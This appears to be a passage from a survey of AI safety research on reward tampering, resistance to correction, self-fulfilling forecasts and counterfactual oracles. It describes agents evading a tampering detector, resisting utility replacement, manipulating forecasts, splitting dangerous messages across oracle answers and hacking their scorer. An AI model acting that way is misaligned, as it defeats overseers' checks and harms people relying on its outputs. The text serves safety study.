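With direct learning, designers also have to specify how feedback relates to what the user wants, including feedback that the agent has corrupted. The agent can't learn this from experience, because it never observes the intended reward. If the designers specify this relationship incorrectly, the agent may dismiss a correction it should accept. The counterfactual method avoids this difficulty if the agent can learn how the user responds and the user would respond the same way in the imagined case. But the agent may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe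 policy.

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. The agent would learn about its goal and plan for corrections, but ignore possible changes to the learning process itself. If the learning started to go wrong, the user could replace it with a process that always returns the current reward function, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

### What the repairs to the input assume

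A history-based reward function can always prevent input tampering if some fixed policy reliably does the task, since the function can reward the agent only while it follows that policy. In the grid, it would give reward if the agent took one step up, took one step right and then stopped. But designers who knew the right policy could usually just program it. A useful history-based function would have to recognise many different ways of succeeding, which is much harder.

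Belief-based reward is Hibbard's idea in another form. It works in the grid because the agent sees the real diamonds before it tampers with anything and can clear its view again later. A model of future observations therefore predicts better if it tracks where the real diamonds are. More generally, the method requires that observations sometimes show whether the task is going well and that the reward function interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. If the function wrongly counts some beliefs as success, the agent may try to acquire those beliefs.

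The agent could also tamper with the predictive model. As with the reward function, an agent that foresees changes to its model may try to prevent them, while an agent that ignores that possibility has no reason to interfere.

These results are about what would help an agent that maximises the objective in its diagram. Everitt and colleagues set aside the possibility that training produces a system with some other objective.

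### An early test of decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues tested a different fix on neural networks in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). A supervisor rates each action after considering its long-term consequences. The agent only has to learn which action rates highest in its present situation, so it can leave judgements about the future to the supervisor. The method can still fail if some action involves tampering that raises that action's own rating.

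*Decoupled approval* prevents this by drawing two actions independently from the agent's policy at each step. The agent carries out one and asks for a rating of the other. Training uses the rating only to adjust how likely the agent is to choose the rated action.

For example, suppose the supervisor rates useful work at 1 and pressing a certain button at 0, but pressing the button adds 100 to the next rating the agent receives. If the agent asks for a rating of the action it takes, pressing the button gets 100 and working gets 1. With decoupled approval, if the agent presses the button with probability q, ratings average 1 + 100q for work and 100q for the button, so work rates higher by 1 on average however often the agent presses the button.

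The test took place in a simulated 3D world called REALab, where agents collected apples. The world stored the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which an agent could push or throw. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent observed ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
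| Ordinary reward learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, two algorithms | 26% and 18% | 9.5 and 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, two algorithms | 12% and 6% | 11.9 and 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning from rewards it could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so a 6% rate is about what one would expect from accidents. Much of the improvement came from training agents on one action at a time. Without decoupling, the approval agents tampered when their route to the apples took them near the blocks, but didn't go looking for blocks to move. Decoupling removed most of the remaining difference from the 6% rate.

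The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, that agent tampered without setting off the detector.

The supervisor in these tests was a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment didn't test whether people could give ratings this good. Training took roughly 100 million steps, far too many for a person to rate. The mathematical guarantee also requires tampering to raise all ratings equally. It fails if an action raises only its own rating, for example by persuading the supervisor that the action is good.

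### Mistakes that apply to the whole world

An agent that cares about real diamonds won't accept pictures of diamonds instead, but this helps only if its designers were right to want diamonds. In the grid, the agent that protects its reward function gathers rocks competently. A reward agent with equally bad instructions might just seize its reward and be dangerous only to people who threatened it, whereas a mistaken goal about the world can cause harm even if nobody interferes. The repairs don't help with mistaken goals, and Everitt and colleagues leave open how to specify a good reward function.

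*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes a hypothetical company, Omniscience, whose AI talks to everyone through electronic companions and learns in detail how people influence one another. The chief executive can't follow the AI's model of society and just tells it to maximise profits. The AI will commit a harmful act that raises profits if it can find a way to avoid the legal consequences. Its goal is about the real world and doesn't involve fooling its own sensors, so a fix for wireheading wouldn't change what it does.

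An agent with a model-based goal can also fail because its model is wrong. Hibbard points out that someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. A bad model would also harm a reward agent's plans, but that agent would notice that its reward was low. An agent with a model-based goal also uses the model to determine whether it has succeeded. If the model wrongly shows that the lamp is lit, the agent has no reason to press another button until an observation corrects the model.

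### Resistance to correction

The realistic agent would also resist its designers if they gave it the wrong utility function and tried to replace that function, because it would expect the replacement to do worse by its present standard. Everitt and colleagues noted in 2016 that the same reasoning could lead it to remove its own ability to learn, if learning works by changing its utility function. It might also stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers the utility it expects.

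A reward agent would also resist some changes, but people may be able to secure its cooperation with few resources, whereas an agent that wants a billion real diamonds may accept nothing less. Repairs that make an agent open to correction are therefore especially important for world-directed goals, and each depends on the assumptions already described.

An agent that learns what people want and tries to provide it may also find it easier to manipulate them into wanting something else. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* proposes a utility function that scores the world at one time by the values people have at another. If the agent is scored by the values people held before it acted, it gains nothing by changing people's values. But it would then keep serving the old values even after people had changed their minds for good reasons, unless the designers also gave it a way to follow such changes.

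### Making a goal refer to real things

Internal goals are easier to specify in one respect, because the designers know which wire carries the reward. To give an agent a goal about bridges, they need a way to identify bridges in its model, which may change as the agent learns. In the 2021 paper's example, one model might represent 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while a later model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still interpreted the numbers the old way would encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed.

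In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski considers a system that learns its model only by trying to predict well and separately learns a classifier that picks out bridge-building in that model. People train the classifier on labelled examples, including some in which a video of a bridge fools the camera. If the system later finds a new way to fool itself, the classifier should reject the plan because it doesn't involve building a bridge. When the model changes, the system can retrain the classifier on the original examples.

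However, another concept fits those examples at least as well as bridge-building does: the physical situations that people recorded for this particular system and labelled as bridge-building. If somebody mislabelled a half-built bridge, this concept would still fit the label, but the intended one wouldn't. More examples of failure can't rule this concept out, because they would have to be labelled both as bridge-building and as not bridge-building.

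A goal about the state of the whole world can also refer to the agent, since the agent's sensors are part of the world. In an appendix to their paper on value reinforcement learning, Everitt and Hutter warn that some utility functions directly endorse self-delusion. If a value learner's candidate utility functions include one that gives high utility to states with a rigged sensor, the agent may have an incentive to rig its sensor even though it is maximising a function of the world's state. Everitt and Hutter therefore distinguish utility functions that ignore the condition of the sensors from those that depend on it, but designers can use this distinction only if they can tell which part of the model represents the sensors.

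Demski tentatively proposes fixing this by asking people about imaginary cases, including bridges in worlds where nobody is labelling anything. Their answers could distinguish real bridge-building from the record of what people labelled. The system would first have to explain its concepts in terms people understand, which Demski considers a large problem in itself. Explaining them could get harder as models improve. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* predicts that future systems will learn models too complex for human minds, and compares understanding Omniscience's model of society to taking the square root of billion-digit numbers in one's head.

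## Goals of predicting accurately

Designers who want an AI to make forecasts don't have to work out which part of its world model represents, for example, a bridge. They can score each forecast by comparing it with what happens. Getting a good score is an internal goal, but it is less harmless than it sounds. People act on forecasts, so a forecaster can sometimes improve its score by changing what happens rather than only watching.

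### Why scoring rules reward honesty

A *scoring rule* is a formula for grading a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Under the squared-error rule, someone who gives rain a 70% chance gets an error of (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. A rule is *proper* if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probability they believe, and *strictly proper* if they should expect a worse score from any other report.

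Squared error is strictly proper. If an event has a true chance p and the forecast is q, then

expected squared error = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term measures the forecaster's mistake. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and it falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A forecaster with no influence over the event can reduce only the first term, by reporting q = p. The logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper. Language models train on a version of it.

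This reasoning fails if the forecast changes p, because the forecaster can then reduce the second term as well. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes the forecast does not change p, an assumption McCarthy stated openly in a 1956 paper.

### A forecast that decides a bank's fate

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of whether a bank will fail, and worried readers withdraw their money. If the AI forecasts a chance of failure q, the true chance becomes 0.05 + 0.9q. The forecast is accurate only when q = 0.05 + 0.9q, which gives q = 0.5. The expected squared error is 0.05 + 0.8q(1 − q).

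| Announced chance of failure | True chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 14% | 0.122 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 86% | 0.122 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.05 |

The accurate forecast gets the worst score. A forecaster that minimises its error announces 0 or 1. Either announcement is wrong by five percentage points and largely determines whether the bank survives. Both score equally well, so the goal gives the forecaster no reason to choose the one that saves the bank.

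*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank run whose probability depends on the forecast in a more complicated way, so that forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. Under squared error, the 10% and 90% forecasts both have an expected error of 0.09. Announcing that a run is certain makes its true chance 94.6% and lowers the expected error to 0.054, while no forecast that a run is unlikely gets below about 0.078. A forecaster whose only goal is a good score will therefore announce a certain run, which will probably cause one.

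### Choosing between predictions that would come true

A self-fulfilling prediction helps cause the outcome it forecasts. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* also defines the opposite, a prediction that makes its outcome less likely, as when a collision warning leads a driver to brake. If the true probabilities vary continuously with the forecast, at least one accurate forecast exists, and possibly several.

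In Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a start-up is building a machine that will forecast everything for everyone. An intern points out that people will trade shares and vote according to its forecasts, so several different forecasts could each come true, and the machine must have some way of picking one. The founder suggests picking at random. The intern objects that the fate of whole nations may depend on the choice, and wants to teach the machine human values so that it can pick the best future. But people wanted a machine that only forecasts in large part because human values are hard to specify.

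The problem can arise even without an explicit utility function. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) considers a system that only predicts the next observation in a series. If its predictions are released, they are correct only if they still come true after people have seen them.

The machine also doesn't have to know much about itself to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, imagined a version that models most of the world roughly and adds detail only where this improves its forecasts, so it may never model itself closely. The follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, suggests that believing in very good predictors could be enough. For example, if the machine expects a trusted forecaster to announce a bank run, it will forecast a run too, even if it doesn't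 realise that it is that forecaster.

### Optimising a forecast and refitting it

Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term *performative prediction* in 2020 for predictions that influence what they predict. A prediction is *performatively optimal* if no other prediction would score better when each is scored in the world it would bring about. It is *performatively stable* if no other prediction would score better in the world it has itself brought about. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a prediction is stable if and only if it is accurate.

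In the first bank example, the optimal forecasts are 0 and 1, and the only stable one is 0.5. Suppose the developers publish a forecast of 0.9 for many similar banks, record the share that fail, and use that share as the next forecast. With a forecast of 0.9, 86% fail, so the next forecast is 0.86. With that forecast, 82.4% fail, and each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 0.5. The process never compares the effects of different forecasts, so it converges to 0.5, the accurate forecast, even though 0.5 has the worst score.

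Refitting therefore produces accurate forecasts in the long run, but it can still lead to a bad outcome. On the curve with three accurate forecasts, it ends at 10% if the first forecast was below 60%, and at 90% if it was above. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that such procedures could be safer than optimising, because the result depends on accidents such as the starting point, not on a goal. But a bank run harms depositors just as much when it results from such an accident.

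### What a better scoring rule can do

Changing the scoring rule does not always solve this problem. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper rule, there are cases where exactly one forecast would be accurate but another scores better. This can happen even when the world dampens the forecast's influence. They also showed that if the relationship between forecasts and outcomes is random and smooth, then under mild conditions a forecast that leaves every outcome possible is almost never both accurate and the best-scoring one.

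A forecast with less influence on the outcome can even be less accurate. If announcing a forecast of q made the chance of failure 0.2 + 0.5q, the accurate forecast would be 0.4, with an expected squared error of 0.24. Announcing 0 would lower the expected squared error to 0.2, but the chance of failure would then be 0.2, so the forecast would be off by 20 percentage points, compared with five in the first bank example.

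For yes-or-no questions, designers can make the best-scoring forecast as accurate as they like if they know a limit on how sharply outcomes respond to forecasts. To do this, they need a scoring rule that penalizes mistakes far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. An AI trained this way might forecast poorly wherever the reward for accuracy is small. It would also still prefer some accurate forecasts to others, always choosing the highest or lowest available.

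With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random relationships between forecasts and five possible outcomes, scoring the forecasts with a form of squared error. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.1. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) presents a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but its model covers only yes-or-no forecasts and adds audits.

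### Forecasters in competition

Another approach is to ask the forecaster what would happen after each action a decision maker could take. The decision maker sees these forecasts and then chooses an action. But only the forecast for the chosen action can be scored, so the forecaster gains by steering the decision maker towards predictable actions.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm. Action A has a 50% chance of success and action B a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the decision maker picks A, and the forecaster's expected score under the logarithmic rule is −0.69. If it claims A has only a 20% chance, the decision maker picks B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score improves to −0.56. Othman and Sandholm proved that with a single forecaster, no rule that treats all outcomes alike can reliably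 lead the decision maker to the best action.

Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and give each its own score minus the average score of the others. In the simplest version, the decision maker believes the most favourable forecast for each action. If one forecaster falsely gives A a 20% chance and the other honestly gives it 50%, the decision maker still picks A. Their expected scores are −0.92 and −0.69 before subtraction, and about −0.22 and +0.22 after it, so the dishonest forecaster does worse. A forecaster also wouldn't gain by steering the decision maker towards B, because B's more predictable outcome would raise both forecasters' scores equally.

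Hudson proved that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster could gain by changing only its own reports, the decision maker takes the best action and all forecasts for that action are honest. Among scoring rules that treat outcomes alike, only those with this zero-sum form can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to create these incentives by accident. Forecasts for actions not taken may still be wrong, but making the decision partly at random can correct the forecasts for any action that might be selected.

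The proofs assume that the forecasters all know the true probabilities and that they reach an equilibrium. The list of actions also has to be detailed enough that a forecast can't influence how an action is carried out. In one of Hudson's examples, a professor asks about nearby restaurants without specifying the dishes. A forecaster can then predict that the professor won't enjoy the meal, which makes the professor more likely to order a cheap dish. The method also requires the forecast to affect the outcome through the decision maker's choice, so it would suit a regulator deciding whether to guarantee deposits better than a newspaper whose readers all react separately.

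Hudson tested the method on small neural networks with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. Without competition, the networks became very accurate about whichever action the decision maker chose but less accurate overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. Competition prevented this. It also removed manipulation that a network had already learned. The version that used two differing forecasts from one network did so faster than cutting the link between forecasts and decisions during training. The proofs don't cover forecasters that disagree, but this result is some evidence that the method still works when they do.

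### Incentives that a learning algorithm can hide

A forecaster trained on a fixed archive can't gain from manipulation, because its predictions can't change the answers. If its outputs shape the data it will train on later, manipulation can improve its accuracy, but whether it learns to manipulate depends on the learning algorithm.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive *hidden* when some behaviour would improve performance but the learner acts as though it wouldn't. In one of the paper's tests, a model repeatedly guesses two random numbers, each averaging zero, so its best guess is 0 for both. But guessing above 0.5 for one makes the other easier to predict next time. A model trained with ordinary gradient descent, which responds only to the present error, passed the test by guessing close to zero.

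The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of the model at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. A copy that happens to guess high loses some accuracy at first but has an easier task later, so it can outlast the others. With large populations, the models often learned to give up early accuracy for an easier task later, even though the measure of success had not changed.

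A similar effect appeared in a simulated news service, where showing users articles on a topic made them more interested in it. Population-based training made the system better at predicting clicks but also made users' interests drift faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried moving the copies between separate environments so that each copy's influence benefited a different copy. This largely solved the problem in the simple tests but not in the news service.

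Even without competing copies, an algorithm can learn to act on an incentive that its designers meant to hide. In another test, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its immediate reward but raised its reward on the next step. A standard algorithm set to value only immediate reward should have defected, but in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Because the agent usually repeated its last move, it tended to cooperate just after it had cooperated, when rewards were higher, and the algorithm attributed those higher rewards to the current move.

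These results show that designers can't predict such behaviour from the scoring rule alone. They don't establish how common it is in practice, because the systems were tiny and had opportunities for manipulation built in.

Training on a fixed archive removes the reward for manipulation during training, but it does not determine what the system will do afterwards. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein (2023) point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that the archive contains no cases in which the system's forecast affected the outcome. A consequence-blind forecaster, which chooses its answer without regard to the effects of giving it, would therefore fit the archive as well as one that takes those effects into account, and the difference would appear only once people started reading the forecasts.

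### The dark room

According to some theories in neuroscience, the brain works to minimise its prediction errors. Critics have objected that an animal with this aim should find a dark, silent room and stay there, which is known as the *dark room problem*. Karl Friston and colleagues replied in 2012 that animals expect to eat and move about, so an empty room would soon violate their expectations.

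That answer depends on the animal's expectations reflecting its needs. An AI scored only on how well its forecasts match its observations may have no such expectations, and the prediction-seeking agent with a delusion box ended up in a situation much like the dark room. If the AI can't simplify its observations, it might prefer a simpler world. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, warn that highly predictable worlds are generally not good, since living people are harder to predict than dead ones.

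### Asking a predictor what people would write

Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless consider predictors the safest known way to get work at or slightly above human level out of large language models and similar systems. The predictors they have in mind model the world and the "cameras" that record it. For a language model, the camera is the process that collects text from the internet. Users supply some observations, and the model predicts what else the camera would record. For instance, a user could describe researchers starting a project and ask for the report they would publish a year later.

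The goal of predicting accurately is appealing partly because it is simple, so training may be more likely to instil it than a complicated set of values. Hubinger and colleagues also assume that the model optimizes each prediction separately, without trying to make later ones easier. Such a model would not turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would.

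That exception is serious because a predictor with no ambitions can still write what an ambitious AI would write. An exceptionally strong chess game most likely came from a human champion in 1990, but almost certainly came from a machine by 2022. Similarly, if users ask for research far better than people produce, the predictor may assign a high probability to a powerful AI having written it, possibly to manipulate readers. When Hubinger and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5 write an article about the future of AI and then prompted it to name the author, it output "an AI writer".

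The recommended precautions are to describe situations in which people are the likely authors and never to ask for more than the model can deliver. Without them, the method works only if the future is already safe, since a model that predicts dangerous AIs may reproduce what they would write. A perfectly accurate model could do this too, so better accuracy wouldn't solve the problem.

To avoid self-fulfilling predictions, Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking the model about the past or about a world with no powerful AI. Telling the model to ignore the effects of its answer may not be enough, because other AIs might anticipate the answer and act on it. But if the imagined world is too unlikely, the model may infer that something strange, such as a deceptive AI, explains it.

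### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed another kind of predictor in 2025, called *Scientist AI*. It would estimate whether statements are true, whereas a language model learns to continue human text. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes training data that present measurements, proofs and computed results as facts, but record nearly everything else as something somebody said. If a flat-earth website claims that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the data record only that the website made this claim. The predictor has to explain why people say what they do, and the truth of a claim is one possible explanation. Stories about people who lie or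 cling to power would then give the predictor evidence about people without training it to behave like them.

Training must also be *consequence-invariant*: developers may not reward, rank or select a predictor because of what its answers cause. The predictor can still estimate those effects when asked. In the first bank example, it would estimate that publishing a 10% chance of failure leads to a true chance of 14%. A separate program would search for a forecast that stays accurate after publication. If it found several, it would choose among them using explicit rules that people can inspect.

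On the curve with three accurate forecasts, the rules could require the program to publish 10%. Someone must still decide that a surviving bank is better, much as Demski's intern wanted, but that decision is no longer hidden inside the predictor. Hubinger and colleagues had objected that rewarding a predictor for desirable outcomes amounts to building an agent. Bengio and colleagues accept that the complete system may be an agent, but try to keep its agency in the surrounding program.

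Their main safety result is an upper limit:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

All possible predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective, and R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training has favoured any predictor. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

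Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny, because carrying out a harmful plan would require many false safety estimates that fit together. They expect C to be modest, because nothing in the training rewards that coordination. They answer the objection that training might produce a hidden planner anyway by arguing that such a planner would also need a coordinated set of errors, which the training objective penalises. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it. The inequality holds for any value of C, including the very large value C would have if training strongly favoured hidden planners.

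The design is also unfinished. Bengio and colleagues specify what the system that labels the data must achieve, but don't provide an algorithm for it. Their result doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data, deliberate misuse, or several predictors that interact. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger arrangement, in which it might forecast the effects of a software patch that another AI wants to install. Scientist AI would still need independent verification and operational controls.

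Consequence-invariance also covers only one training run at a time. Events after a predictor's release can enter its successor's training data as ordinary observations, and customers will still choose between competing predictors. Hudson lists economic competition as one way manipulative forecasts could arise without anyone training for them. If a newspaper kept whichever forecaster had the lowest average error on bank failures, it would drop the one that honestly said 50% and keep one that announced 0% or 100%.

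## Oracles that answer as if nobody will read them

The forecaster in the bank example could lower its error by pushing the outcome towards 0 or 1 only because people read the forecast before anyone scored it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads. The proposal is for an *oracle*, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions.

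The worst-case assumption is that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it, which would bring it the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward would give that answer. Developers could remove this motive by always switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer, but then it would have no reason to give a useful answer either.

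### Erasure events

A *counterfactual oracle* can earn reward only on rare, random occasions called erasure events. Each question goes like this:

1. The oracle writes an answer without knowing whether an erasure will happen.
2. A random process decides whether it does.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the outcome, rewards the oracle for accuracy and ends the episode.

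An answer that persuades people to release the oracle no longer increases its reward. By the time anyone reads the answer, the oracle has already received a reward of 0 and the episode is over. In episodes where the oracle can still get a reward, nobody reads the answer, and the scorer treats it as a bad forecast.

The best answer follows from the reward formula. Let F be the quantity in question, such as a company's profit, let o be the oracle's answer, and let E be the erasure event. I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The reward is

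R = I_E × S(F, o)

where S is a proper scoring rule. With squared error, S = −(F − o)², and the expected reward is

−P(E) × [(o − m)² + v]

where m and v are the mean and variance of F given an erasure. Since nobody reads the answer during an erasure, o can't change m or v. The oracle can only shrink (o − m)², and the best it can do is answer o = m, the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. The bank forecaster gained by making the outcome less uncertain, but here that uncertainty, v, is out of reach. The probability of an erasure only scales the reward, so the best answer is the same whether erasures happen one time in ten or one time in a thousand.

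People can also ask an oracle which outcome is most likely and how likely it is. If the oracle names an outcome and gives it probability o, one suitable rule sets the reward at 2o − o² if the outcome occurs and −o² if it doesn't. For an outcome with a true chance p, the highest expected reward is p², which the oracle gets by reporting o = p. That is 0.36 for an outcome with a 60% chance and 0.09 for one with a 30% chance, so the oracle names the more likely one.

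### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. The network had one hidden layer of 128 neurons. If nobody read the forecast, company i made a profit of 26 − i. If people read it, investors and customers reacted, and the profit became 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast.

Company 20 makes a profit of 6 when nobody reads the forecast, so the trained oracle answers 6. When people read that forecast, the real profit becomes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is too low by 1.8. A self-fulfilling forecast p would have to satisfy p = 4.2 + 0.6p, which gives p = 10.5. The oracle isn't trained to give that answer, because it would be wrong by 4.5 whenever the scorer checked it.

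The network learned only from erasures, the cases where nobody read its forecast. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's plot, its error on those forecasts fell to zero as erasures accumulated. Its error on forecasts that people read didn't fall to zero, because the network was still predicting what profits would be if nobody read the forecast. Even a network that had learned those profits exactly would predict 23% less than the real profit for each profitable company, with an average squared error of about 19 across all 26 companies.

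This confirms the algebra but is weak evidence about a capable oracle. The network's only input was which company to forecast, so it could not work out that readers existed or how to manipulate them.

### What people can ask

The scorer has to work without human help, so each question needs a precise meaning and an answer that a machine can check. Armstrong had to remind people of this during his 2019 contest for good questions to ask oracles. People may also have to act during an erasure to make the answer checkable. For example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people still test the treatment when an erasure hides the oracle's answer.

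According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best entries for the counterfactual oracle asked it what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. For example, it could predict the report that a research team would write over the next year. If the prediction were erased, the team would spend the year writing the report, and a program would measure how closely the prediction matched it. Otherwise, people would have the predicted report immediately. But a program that compares two long texts is much more complicated than one that subtracts two numbers, so a capable oracle would have more chances to fool it.

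Feedback is also slow. If one in every 100 answers is erased, the oracle has to answer about 50,000 questions to get 500 scores. A score for a one-year forecast also takes a year to arrive. More frequent erasures would speed up learning but leave people without an answer more often.

Even a perfect answer describes what would happen if nobody read it. This may not matter much for the bank. If its chance of failure is 5% when no forecast appears, the oracle announces 5%, and the true chance is 9.5% by the earlier formula. The announcement is slightly inaccurate, but much better for depositors than one that says failure is certain. The gap can matter more when officials ask how many people will leave the coast before a storm and then publish the answer as a warning. The oracle's number leaves out everyone who leaves because of the warning, so officials who rely on it will send too few buses.

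### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a list of answers that the developers believe is safe. In the extreme case, the oracle can answer only yes or no. Developers who want a longer list could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

The oracle's reward must depend on one question at a time. If the oracle cared about its total reward over many questions, it could spell out a dangerous message through a series of individually harmless answers. Separate oracles could do the same together. Suppose developers trust messages of up to five bits but want to choose among 1,024 answers, which takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half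 before asking for the second. If they can only check the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a message that gets both released.

Since people read the answers, they can also help score them. To find a promising research project, they could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better they think its choice turned out. But predictions can again be self-fulfilling, for instance if investors buy whichever share the oracle names. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle stayed silent. The worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

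### Training on a random sample

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explained that the counterfactual oracle is close to ordinary machine learning. An erasure means that the system has picked a question for training. The training is supervised learning, in which a program compares each answer with a label, the correct answer, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. The oracle's answer must not influence how the label is produced. Training continues as long as people use the oracle, so it can adapt when the world changes.

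Random selection has an advantage over training on a fixed archive. To explain why, Dai quotes Paul Christiano, who had proposed a similar scheme for predicting what human overseers would say. If the oracle can't tell in advance which questions the system will use for training, those questions can't differ noticeably from the others. An oracle that behaves well on the training questions must therefore behave well on the rest.

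This guarantee is weaker for rare failures. With erasures on 1% of questions, an oracle that gave a dangerous answer once in a million questions would do so during an erasure once in 100 million questions. People would read about 99 such answers for each one that was scored.

Dai thought it was wrong or misleading for Armstrong and O'Rourke to call their designs both safe and useful, because several problems remained. The oracle might perform badly, perhaps harmfully, while adjusting to a change in the world. If it couldn't predict people exactly, it might approximate them with something human-like that had non-human values. It might also believe that it was in a simulation whose operators would one day alter its training signal, and give an answer that suited those operators. Training might also fail to produce a model with the intended goal.

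### Attacking the scorer

Dai's post originally argued that the oracle couldn't cheat if only a simple, secure scoring program saw its answer during training. Alex Turner objected in the comments that this was a large assumption. The scoring program is a physical system in the same world as the oracle, so its output can differ from the accuracy it is supposed to measure. If the only defence is that the program is hard to hack, the developers are still running a system that looks for ways to hurt them.

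Dai replied that keeping the answer in a memory buffer and comparing it with an independent label should at least make the risk much smaller. That seems right, since the oracle could no longer influence the label through people who had read its answer. But a smaller risk falls short of Armstrong and O'Rourke's aim, which was to protect people from an arbitrarily intelligent oracle.

Christiano argued that gradient descent wouldn't train the oracle to hack the scorer, so the problem was which goal the trained model would end up with. Dai then compared two models, one that tries to minimise the real distance between its answer and the label and one that tries to minimise the number the scorer reports. They behave identically in training unless one of them gets a chance to hack the scorer. Even the first model has an incentive to interfere, because it could change the label to match its answer.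 For instance, it could forecast a profit of 0 and then break out and bankrupt the company. Developers would need a model that minimises the real distance while acting as though it had no influence on the label, even when it did. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and wasn't sure that training could produce it.

### Several oracles at once

Each erasure hides only one oracle's answer. A commenter on Dai's post imagined several groups independently building counterfactual oracles to predict the stock market. Each oracle would train on outcomes that the others had influenced, so together they could learn to make the manipulative predictions that erasure is supposed to prevent.

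Company 20 shows how this could happen. Suppose two oracles forecast its profit, and investors respond to the average of whatever forecasts they can see. When an erasure hides oracle A's forecast, investors still see oracle B's forecast, b, so the profit is 4.2 + 0.6b. A learns to answer 4.2 + 0.6b, and B learns to answer 4.2 + 0.6a. Both equations hold only when both oracles answer 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast. If each oracle's forecast is erased independently 1% of the time, the erasures occasionally coincide, but this lowers the answers only to about 10.4. If the developers use the same random draw for both, so that the erasures always coincide, both oracles learn to answer 6.

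Hudson and Treutlein illustrate the same problem with OpenAI and DeepMind each asking their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. They argue that the pair of oracles effectively searches for a self-fulfilling forecast. For company 20, the only result would be an inflated profit. On the bank curve with three accurate forecasts, a pair that started above 60% could settle at 90%.

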